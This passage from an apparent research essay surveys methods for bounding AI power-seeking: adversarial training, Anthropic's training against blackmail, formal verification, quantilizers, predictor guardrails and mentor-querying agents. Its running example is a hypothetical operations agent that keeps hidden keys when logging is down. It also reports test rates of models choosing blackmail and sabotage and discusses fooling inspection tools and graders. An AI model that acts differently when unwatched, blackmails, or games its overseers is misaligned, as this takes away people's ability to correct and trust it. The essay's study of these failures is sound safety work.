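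A developer could use the overseer's verdict only as a final test and start again if the agent fails. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, doubts that this would catch an agent actively trying to fool the tools used to inspect it. In relaxed adversarial training, the developer instead trains the agent both to do its task and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, in the hope of preventing deception from developing.

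Christiano, quoted in the notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, warns that many rounds of training on the overseer's verdict might remove exactly the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If the tools reveal that the operations agent checks whether logging is down before it handles keys, training might remove the check or move it to a part of the network that the tools can't read. Either change would satisfy the overseer. Christiano would use this method only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. Otherwise, a developer who finds a potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

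Both concerns seem right, and which matters more depends on how strong the tools are. If they are weak, it is probably better to keep at least one out of training, so that the developer has a check the agent hasn't learned to pass.

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. The adversary changes the numbers inside the network as it processes an ordinary input, and the developer trains the model to behave well anyway:

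min over θ of the average over x of [max over small changes δ of p_θ(x, δ)].

The adversary might find a change that makes the operations agent act as if logging were down, without building a realistic outage. It might even reproduce the internal effect of seeing the RSA-2048 primes, if the permitted changes are large enough. But some changes correspond to no possible input, and training against those could make the agent worse at its job for no benefit. If the limit on δ is too small, the adversary won't reach the trigger.

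Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training in 2024 as a defense against unforeseen failures. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applied it to how models refuse harmful requests, and *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) applied it to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Refusing a dangerous request from a user is quite different from passing up a chance to gain power during a long task, so success at the first would be only weak evidence of success at the second.

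### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A beginner at Go who is told how to avoid the ring attack can then handle rings of any shape. The programs that Tseng and colleagues trained never learned this general lesson. Some developers hope that language models can learn such lessons, since these models can learn from explanations as well as examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from choosing blackmail and similar acts in staged dilemmas. Anthropic began much as an adversarial trainer would, by generating thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. It then tried training on answers in which the model also discussed its ethics and values, and finally on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful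 advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
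| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, even though the model never had to act in the advice conversations. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

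Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of misalignment measured on the test but didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The Go programs likewise beat the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones.

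Anthropic's researchers think the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training used ordinary chats without tools. Faced with a dramatic office crisis, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

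A developer could write training conversations for the operations agent in which an administrator asks whether to keep a secret login for emergencies, and the model explains why hidden access is a bad idea and suggests a recovery account that everyone knows about. The agent might then leave keys alone even in a situation that no search had found.

These results are encouraging, but they are still averages. A 1 percent rate on the operations agent's 1,000 dangerous inputs would mean ten events a year, and a low average over staged dilemmas puts almost no limit on the rate for the worst dilemma.

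In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. A developer can use this to steer what a model learns from its examples. It also means that good behavior on every training example doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well the first time it has a real chance to take a key.

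### Checking what the training rewards

A developer can also try to avoid teaching power-seeking. An agent might learn it from a task that rewards gaining unauthorized access. It might also learn to gather resources in a game where that is allowed, then do the same on a company's servers.

Anthropic looked for both problems in the training environments for Mythos Preview, the simulated tasks in which the model earned rewards. It gave an early version of the model information about how each environment worked and asked it to score the environment out of 100. Anthropic asked the model to consider whether high rewards went to strategies that would be worrying if used after release, even if they were harmless in the simulation. No environment scored above 18. People reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the 0.3 percent that the model had failed to score, and found nothing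 concerning.

Anthropic had no precise definition of a task narrow enough to be safe, and an early version of Mythos Preview graded the environments meant to train Mythos Preview. A model that already leaned toward power-seeking might not flag an environment that encouraged it. A developer could check the grader by having a different model repeat the scoring and by secretly adding some environments that do reward power-seeking. If the grader caught only 12 of 20 added environments, its low scores for the original ones would be much weaker evidence that they don't reward power-seeking.

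The check also tests environments one at a time, so it could miss a habit that a model learns from many harmless tasks combined. It can't find tendencies that the model picked up earlier from ordinary text.

### Keeping some attacks in reserve

Developers can't use the same failures to both train and test an agent, whatever the training method. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against their finished program, and Kutasov and colleagues compared models on audits that differed from the training data. Both found a weakness that the old test no longer revealed.

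Suppose the developer of the operations agent finds ten kinds of input that lead the agent to seek power, such as tasks that involve replacing keys during an outage or closing the accounts of people who have left. The developer trains the agent on eight kinds and uses the other two only for testing. If the rate of power-seeking falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent on the eight but only to 8 percent on the other two, the agent has mostly learned to avoid seeking power on the kinds of input it was trained on. If the rate falls to 0.1 percent on all ten, the agent has probably learned something more general, though it could still seek power on a kind of input that nobody thought of.

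The reserved cases stop being a useful test once the developer trains on them, or keeps adjusting the training until the agent passes. The developer then needs new kinds of failure, preferably found by people who didn't design the first search. An outside assessor could keep some of these from the developer and report only the overall failure rate, so that the developer can't fix them one by one.

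## Proving a bound on power-seeking

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but its reliability depends on its assumptions. Researchers have proposed several kinds of proof, which differ mainly in whether people have to trust a model of the world, the habits of human operators, a training process, or a mentor who answers the agent's questions.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

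*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove things only about the agent's outputs. It might prove, for example, that the operations agent never writes to the file that lists the administrators' keys. But the agent could still get lasting access by restoring an old backup that contains a key it once used. A proof that rules this out needs a world model that includes backups and every other route to lasting access.

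The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on all inputs, which would satisfy a worst-case standard for the inputs the proof covers. A verifier could also prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or estimate that limit with a method that becomes more accurate with more computation. These weaker guarantees could support a limit on the agent's average rate of power-seeking.

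All of them depend on the world model, and we can write that dependence as

Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(violation if the model is right) + Pr(the model is wrong).

If the proof puts the first term at one in a billion but the company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, the overall bound is about 1 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to overestimate what could go wrong where possible, and they suggest using several models. These measures help, but a very cautious model may make it impossible to prove that any useful agent is safe.

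Dalrymple and colleagues justify all this work by arguing that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may have a good record for its first million miles, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. They also point out that about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory eventually cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI agent, unlike a bridge, might look for flaws in the calculations meant to guarantee its safety.

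### Why "does not seek power" is hard to specify

To prove that an AI system never does anything that could plausibly harm a person, we first need mathematical definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. Power-seeking is at least as hard to define, because a verifier would need an exact test for what counts as an attempt, as influence, and as permission.

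Access is the easiest part. Let A(t) be the set of permissions the agent holds at time t, and G(t) the set that people have granted it. The specification could then be

A(t) ⊆ G(t) at every time t,

which means that the agent never holds a permission it wasn't given. This would catch an extra key. It would miss an agent that talks a tired administrator into approving access it doesn't need, because the new access counts as granted. It would also miss an agent that words its reports so that managers never consider replacing it, since influence over managers doesn't appear on any list of permissions.

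Broader definitions of power-seeking also cover legitimate actions. A specification that forbade any increase in power, as Turner and colleagues measure it, would stop the operations agent from making backups, which is part of its job.

The company can avoid some of this difficulty by proving something about its servers instead of the agent. For example, it could prove that the program controlling access refuses every request from the agent to change a key. That proof concerns a fairly short program that people wrote, and it holds whatever the agent's goals are. But it shows only that one kind of attempt can't succeed, and it doesn't help with tasks in which the agent is supposed to replace keys.

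Christiano suggested in 2018 that developers could check an agent against a slower model they already trust, instead of writing a definition. Let f(x) be what the agent does on input x, and let J be the trusted model's verdict. The verifier would try to prove that

J(x, f(x)) = acceptable for every x in C.

The trusted model might need an hour to judge one key replacement, which is far too slow for 10 million tasks a year. A proof would extend the model's judgment to all of those tasks without anyone having to run the model on each one or define power.

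However, the proof would have to cover two neural networks, and the trusted model's mistakes would become part of the specification. If the trusted model would approve a cleverly worded request for a permanent login, an agent that makes such requests would meet the specification. Developers also need a good reason to trust the slower model.

### Whether the proofs would be worth having

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what people are worried about.

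Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Software engineers have known the practical limits of formal proof for decades, and Dickson is extremely skeptical that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A supporter of the approach replies in a comment that AI will soon bring both more dangerous attackers and much better mathematical tools. The commenter also wants people to design systems to be verifiable, which is easier than verifying existing ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, considers Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's criticisms the most substantive on record.

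In practice, the dispute seems to depend on how much of the world a proof has to cover. Hatfield-Dodds is right about an agent with free access to a company's servers, because doubt about the world model would outweigh any number in the proof. The objection is weaker for a single component, such as the program that controls access, because engineers may be able to describe its surroundings in a few pages.

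### Choosing among actions that trusted operators would take

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called a quantilizer, which needs no definition of power-seeking. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a trusted human operator would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to γ.

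Suppose operators might handle some task in 100 equally likely ways. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten with the highest scores. If one of those ten leaves a spare key behind, its probability rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. An optimizer would leave the spare key every time if that action had the highest score.

In general, the quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and gives the others a probability of zero. Its probability of taking action a, written Q(a), is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of that action, then

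Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted operators. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this bound as a factor of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The derivation requires that no cost be negative. If the operators sometimes did harm but offset it with good deeds counted as negative costs, the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones.

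The bound holds for every non-negative cost at once, including harms that nobody has thought to write down, which is a large advantage over a specification. The numbers are less impressive. If trusted operators do harm in one task in a million, an operations agent that matched that rate over 10 million tasks a year would still do harm in about 10 of them.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on harm per task | Limit on events a year |
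|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the operators) | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The agent receives only 1,000 dangerous inputs a year. If those are the only tasks in which it can do this harm, the bound in the last row would allow it to do harm in all of them. To lower the limit to one event a year with q = 0.01, the company would need operators who do harm in at most one task in a billion. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion tasks without harm.

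The actual rate of harm may be far below the limit. If an action's score is unrelated to whether it is harmful, a quantilizer does harm about as often as the operators. The rate gets close to the limit when the harmful actions are also the highest-scoring ones. Power-seeking actions could easily be among the highest-scoring, because extra access helps with so many tasks.

Whether the result meets an average-case or a worst-case standard depends on what the company knows about its operators. Let b(x) be the probability that an operator would seek power on input x. The probability that the quantilizer seeks power on that input is at most b(x)/q. If the company knows only the operators' average rate, it can bound only the agent's average rate. If it knew that b(x) was at most one in a billion on every input in a set, then with q = 0.01 the agent would seek power on each of them with probability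 at most one in 10 million. But the company can't get such a bound from records for inputs its operators have never encountered.

A developer could get a similar guarantee by drawing 100 actions from a model that imitates the operators and choosing the best. The chance that a given action appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The guarantee depends on the model being as safe as the operators, on rare inputs as well as common ones.

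Taylor also considered whether a quantilizer might complete its task by starting an ordinary optimizer without these limits. The same bound makes this unlikely if trusted operators almost never do it. Of all methods that stay within the cost limit for every possible cost function, quantilizing gets the highest expected score. A method that gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability would exceed the limit if that action carried all of the cost.

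The bound is weaker for long tasks, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, and the agent applies q = 0.01 to each step separately. The probability of the whole plan can then rise by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. If operators would carry out the plan in one task in a billion, the agent could do so in up to one in 1,000. The agent could instead rank whole plans and apply q once, which limits the factor to 100. But it would then have to choose a plan before seeing how the first step turned out, or rank complete strategies that cover every way the task might go.

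*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) develops a related idea for agents that keep learning. It assumes an initial policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average harm is already below some limit α. The method caps each action's probability under a newer policy at β times its probability under the initial one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The developer chooses β using a set of test cases. The agent stays close to the initial policy when β is small and is almost unconstrained when β is large. This too is an average-case guarantee, because it limits harm averaged over inputs, and it is only as strong as the evidence that the initial policy was safe.

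### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a system that isn't an agent. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates, given its training data, how likely a statement is to be true. Ordinary code around the predictor determines how the estimates are used, and people can inspect that code to see what its goals are.

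The training data distinguishes facts from claims. If a support ticket reads "give this account administrator rights", the data records that the ticket's author wrote those words. The sentence is evidence about the author, and the predictor has no reason to treat it as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues hope that the predictor will learn about people's goals in the same way, without acquiring those goals.

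Training also never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers are not even allowed to choose between saved versions by how they performed in deployment. Cursor's practice of training its coding model on users' reactions would break this rule.

Before releasing a prediction, the surrounding code applies a guardrail. The predictor estimates how much releasing it, compared with giving no prediction, would raise the chance p of some harm H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The increase is measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is an increase of about 2.3. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system gives no prediction.

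The predictor might still underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues call it dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A, over the whole deployment. Their argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor goes as follows:

1. The harms in question require many wrong safety estimates that fit together, or very large errors.
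2. Among predictors with about the same training loss, few have the right pattern of errors. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training.
3. Training doesn't reward the consequences of predictions, so it has no direct reason to favor dangerous predictors within a group. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies their share in any group.

The result is

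Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Whatever group the trained predictor ends up in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C times the share of dangerous predictors that the group started with. That share is at most R, so the chance is at most C × R in each group, and therefore also when averaged over the groups. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

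So the theorem is hard to dispute, and the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

To illustrate why R might be small, the paper describes a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each. If each error had a 1 percent chance and all 10,000 were independent, the probability would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this example does, and the errors could have a common cause. If one flaw made the predictor underestimate the danger of every reply of a certain kind, the probability could be much closer to 1 percent.

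In the operations agent's case, a single wrong estimate on a task where the logs are down might be enough to let through a hidden key. The argument is much less persuasive for a harm like this than for one that requires 10,000 coordinated mistakes.

An appendix gives a sharper limit for each group of predictors:

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

d is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the group can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous ones become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ and K allow for the starting weights or the training happening to favor those patterns. If dΨ is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the limit is e^−900. If dΨ is only 90, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen if the dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss. Errors on very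 rare inputs might have this little effect, which is one reason their requirement to give safety questions a minimum weight in training matters.

The case for a small C relies on a symmetry. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at random, and a published prediction can influence which way it goes. Swapping up and down gives an equivalent situation. A predictor that treats the two directions alike can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer the number toward zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged.

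The paper requires such symmetry of the training process, but not of every predictor that arises during training. The exception for zero may matter for power-seeking. Extra servers would help an agent steer the number in either direction, so a symmetry between the two directions wouldn't by itself discourage the agent from collecting them.

Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as the claim that R is small. They could train many predictors from different starting weights and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

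The bound is a probability over the predictors that training might produce, so it doesn't limit how often a given predictor fails. An unlucky developer could still get a predictor that fails whenever it matters. Of the standards described earlier, the result is closest to a confident bound, with C × R as the chance of being wrong.

Bengio and colleagues exclude a good deal from the result:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation
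- people who misuse an honest predictor
- hazards that even an ideal reading of the training data wouldn't reveal
- training data or starting assumptions that someone has rigged
- hostile queries, including instructions hidden in documents
- agents that developers build around the predictor
- several predictors that interact

The exclusion of agents matters most here. If the company used the predictor to approve the operations agent's actions, it would need a separate argument that the combination was safe. It would also need to check that small risks don't add up. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, each would pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they could multiply the odds by almost 150.

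A simpler fallback result doesn't depend on C or R. With enough computation, the predictor's estimates approach the ideal ones, so the real system becomes safe if a guardrail using the ideal estimates would be safe. But this result holds only in the limit, and a developer has to stop training before then.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

A guardrail that blocks an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is unsafe when, for example, an administrator's key has leaked and somebody has to replace it. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor in such cases. They prove that the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor, and the proof depends on a rule for when to ask.

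Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a on input x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do. The earlier assumption that safe actions carry over to similar situations then becomes

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ measures how different the two inputs are, and L limits how much risk each unit of difference adds. If L is 0.001 and two tasks are 0.1 apart, using the answer from one for the other adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk.

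The agent keeps a list of the inputs the mentor has answered. For each new input, a standard learning method proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar input on which the mentor took that action. If that input is too different from the new one, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning method gets regular feedback.

The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe an input. Over T tasks, the limit on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on the agent's extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table applies these formulas to the operations agent's 100 million tasks over ten years, leaving out constants and logarithms that could make the limits considerably worse.

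| Features (n) | Questions in ten years | Share of tasks | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 million | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 16 million | 16% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 65 million | 65% | 42% |

Even with one feature, the mentor would answer about 460,000 questions a year. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about four people. With ten features, the share of tasks that need a question wouldn't fall to 1 percent until the agent had done 10^84 tasks. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But a company server takes many more than ten features to describe, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the approach can work in principle than for estimating how many people it would need.

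In return, the agent gets an unusually strong guarantee, which limits the total extra chance of catastrophe over its whole working life rather than the average per task. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough in a technical sense, the limit holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses. A second version allows more complicated mentors but requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

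The bound is always relative to the mentor, though. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one task in a million would almost certainly cause at least one over the course of 100 million tasks, and so would an agent that matched the mentor.

The similarity assumption also fits power-seeking poorly. Replacing keys during a logging outage looks almost the same as replacing them on an ordinary day, but the mentor would postpone only the first. If the agent's similarity measure gives the outage little weight, L has to be very large and the guarantee becomes weak. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* acknowledges that the method unrealistically requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly.

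Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty to avoid asking, but argues that developers should make asking part of how they train an agent, not a way to catch one that is already misaligned. If training leaves the agent unsure of its objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer tells it more about that objective. Asking would help prevent power-seeking that comes from a misunderstood goal, but the theorems don't show that training will produce such an agent.

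Plaut describes a 2026 result with Liaw for agents without a mentor. The agent can always fall back on a safe action that achieves nothing, and it tries its normal behavior first on inputs close to those it knows, then gradually on less familiar ones. Its average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero. The proof assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that danger increases gradually as inputs become less familiar. An adversary would violate the first assumption, and a sudden logging outage could violate the second.

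Experiments suggest that recognizing an unfamiliar situation is hard even in simple settings. Plaut and others trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it learned to collect the coin about 95 percent of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent ask for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked when the agent was unsure of its next move. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the agent was stuck, the more likely it was to have asked.

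Language models did better with plain instructions. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them exactly when to quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harm from their next action, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The company could easily add such instructions to the operations agent today, but they come with no proof, and the researchers didn't test whether simply telling the models to be careful would have worked as well.

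## What a worst-case standard costs, and the case for asking less

Telling an agent exactly when to quit takes almost no effort, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will behave well on rare inputs. Methods that target rare inputs usually require more computation and labor, delay the agent's release, and may make it less helpful. Some researchers accept these drawbacks because they think a single failure could leave people unable to correct anything afterward. Others think an agent can be safe without behaving well on every possible input.

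### Computation

In the Go experiments, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program to resist them, and the program still lost to new attacks. A guarantee for every input could take far more computation. Christiano and a commenter discussed how much more in the comments on his 2018 argument that worst-case guarantees are achievable.

The commenter expected a guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, where a query means running the agent on an input or asking for a verdict on what it did. The gap would widen as the agent's surroundings became more complicated. Suppose 60 yes-or-no facts describe a server, such as whether logging is on. They can combine in about 10^18 ways. Checking every combination at a billion a second would take about 36 years, while a few million examples might be enough to train the agent. The gap would be smaller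 if training covered everything that could happen, but mainly because training would then need many more queries.

Christiano replied that checking might not add much if the required property is easy to satisfy and the agent's job is hard. A property is easy if a random model already has it, or if any given model has a close variant that does. For example, a developer could take any version of the operations agent and delete the command that writes to the key file. The agent then never writes to that file directly in any of the 10^18 situations, so nobody has to check them one by one.

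It isn't clear that avoiding power-seeking is easy in this way. An agent whose job is to replace keys needs the command for doing so, and whether a particular key is excessive depends on what the administrators approved. A random network avoids competent power-seeking only because it can't do anything competently. The developer needs a harmless agent close to each skilled one, and nobody has shown that one always exists. Christiano himself called the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might be impossible.

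### Ordinary performance

An agent that has to withstand attacks may also do worse when nobody is attacking. Suppose the operations agent has to judge whether requests for access are genuine. It can call the person back, which gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. It can also combine hundreds of small clues, such as wording and time of day, which raises its accuracy to 99 percent. But a skilled forger can imitate the small clues, so an agent that has to withstand forgers can't rely on them and is right only 95 percent of the time, even when every request is honest.

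| | Uses every clue | Relies on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 100,000 ordinary requests | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Skilled forgeries it accepts | All | 5% |

If accepting a forgery is no worse than any other mistake, relying on the call is better only when the company gets more than about 4,200 skilled forgeries a year. If accepting one does 1,000 times as much harm as any other mistake, five a year are enough to make relying on the call better.

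Researchers have found a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Training a classifier to withstand small malicious changes to pictures has usually made it less accurate on ordinary ones, although more data and larger models have narrowed the gap. The trade-off also depends on what information the agent has. If administrators signed their requests cryptographically, the agent would have an accurate clue that is hard to forge, and it could do well on both rows of the table.

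Redwood Research's injury filter is an encouraging case. Adversarial training didn't make it worse on ordinary excerpts, and Ziegler and colleagues could make it very strict without noticeably worsening the stories, so the main burden was labor.

### Needless refusals

A strict filter also blocks harmless output. On AXRP, Ziegler explains that the story-writing model can keep producing sentences until the filter accepts one. If the filter rejects half of all harmless sentences, this takes about two attempts on average, but if it rejects 99 percent, it takes about 100.

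These rejections can even make an accepted sentence more likely to be harmful. Suppose 1 percent of sentences are harmful and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those. If it accepts every harmless sentence, about one accepted sentence in 100,000 is harmful. If it rejects 90 percent of the harmless sentences and misses just as many harmful ones, the share rises to about one in 10,000. A stricter threshold therefore helps only if it cuts accepted harmful sentences by a larger percentage than accepted harmless ones.

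The operations agent can propose another command before it runs one, but sometimes it has to stop and ask an administrator. If a check wrongly stops 1 percent of its 10 million tasks a year, administrators get 100,000 needless questions, about 100 for every dangerous input. At five minutes each, answering them would take more than four people working full time, and they may soon start approving everything without reading it.

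A developer could instead try to give the agent an absolute rule against taking access. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad idea because an agent that puts a rule above everything else may become obsessed with avoiding even a tiny chance of breaking it. Two absolute rules can also conflict, leaving the agent with no permitted action unless doing nothing is always safe. He would give each rule a large but finite weight.

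Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit from a routine key replacement and 10,000 units from a hidden key, and would lose W units by breaking the rule. It will resist the hidden key only if W is above 10,000. If it thinks each routine replacement has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule, it will still do its job as long as W is below a million. But if the rule is so vague that the chance seems to be one in 1,000, it will do its job only if W is below 1,000, so no value of W meets both conditions. Clearer rules therefore make it possible for an agent to be both useful and hard to tempt.

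### Delay

Suppose a careful developer could release an agent now with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, or spend another year on it and reduce the chance to 0.5 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that a less careful rival releases first, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, then waiting leads to an overall risk of 2.3 percent, slightly worse than releasing now. Waiting lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of releasing first is below one in three.

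This calculation assumes that only the first release matters. If the rival will release its agent anyway and cause the same risk, the careful developer only adds to the danger by hurrying. A rule that made both developers wait would also remove the problem. The possibility of a race therefore supports common standards at least as strongly as it supports lower ones.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

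Some research suggests that certain guarantees are impossible to obtain. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. Developers can't directly reward the AI for being right about such facts.

In one of their examples, an AI learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Either rule would get a perfect score in training. They differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

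The paper proves two results about this problem:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own belief.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that gives the evaluator's answer. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between AIs that do equally well.

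The first result is a problem for a company that wants to ask its agent about hidden keys. If the graders never notice keys added during logging outages, the agent earns the highest score by saying it added none.

The paper is about honesty, but it proves a more general lemma that applies to power-seeking. Suppose two goals call for the same behavior throughout training but very different behavior elsewhere. If training might produce any agent that does equally well in training, it might produce one with the wrong goal. The operations agent could learn "leave no extra keys" or "leave no extra keys that anyone would find". If logging works in every training task, the agent's behavior in training doesn't reveal which goal it has learned.

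The lemma shows only that this may happen. It would still be true if 999,999 out of every million agents that fit the training were harmless. It therefore rules out certainty of safety but sets no minimum level of risk, so the average rate of power-seeking could still be low. It doesn't even rule out meeting Carlsmith's practical standard, since an agent with the wrong goal does no harm if logging never fails.

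Real training may also favor some agents over others that score equally well, perhaps because they are simpler. Developers can include logging outages in training, or look inside the network for signs of the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to provide feedback. The theorem is a strong objection to the claim that good behavior in training proves an agent would never seek power, but it isn't evidence that any particular agent would.

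### Turner on agents that don't look for trouble

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that a good motive doesn't have to survive every input that could corrupt it. He was responding to designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another, a grader, scores them. An AI that searches for the highest score will also find the grader's mistakes.

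Suppose all plans are equally good, but the grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring plan out of 10 will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the top plan out of a million will look about 4.9 points better. If one plan in a million fools the grader completely, a search through a million plans has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such plan. Turner doubts that any grader could withstand a powerful search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

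Turner's solution is to build agents that care about the goal itself. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If the boy cares only about how she rates his behavior, he has more and more reason, as he gets cleverer, to find tricks that raise her rating. If he cares about working hard, such tricks are no use to him, and he has a reason to avoid anything that would make him stop caring about work.

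Such motives can fail in particular situations. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he can avoid the house and try to change. An operations agent that knew it handled keys badly during outages could postpone tasks that involve them until the outage ends.

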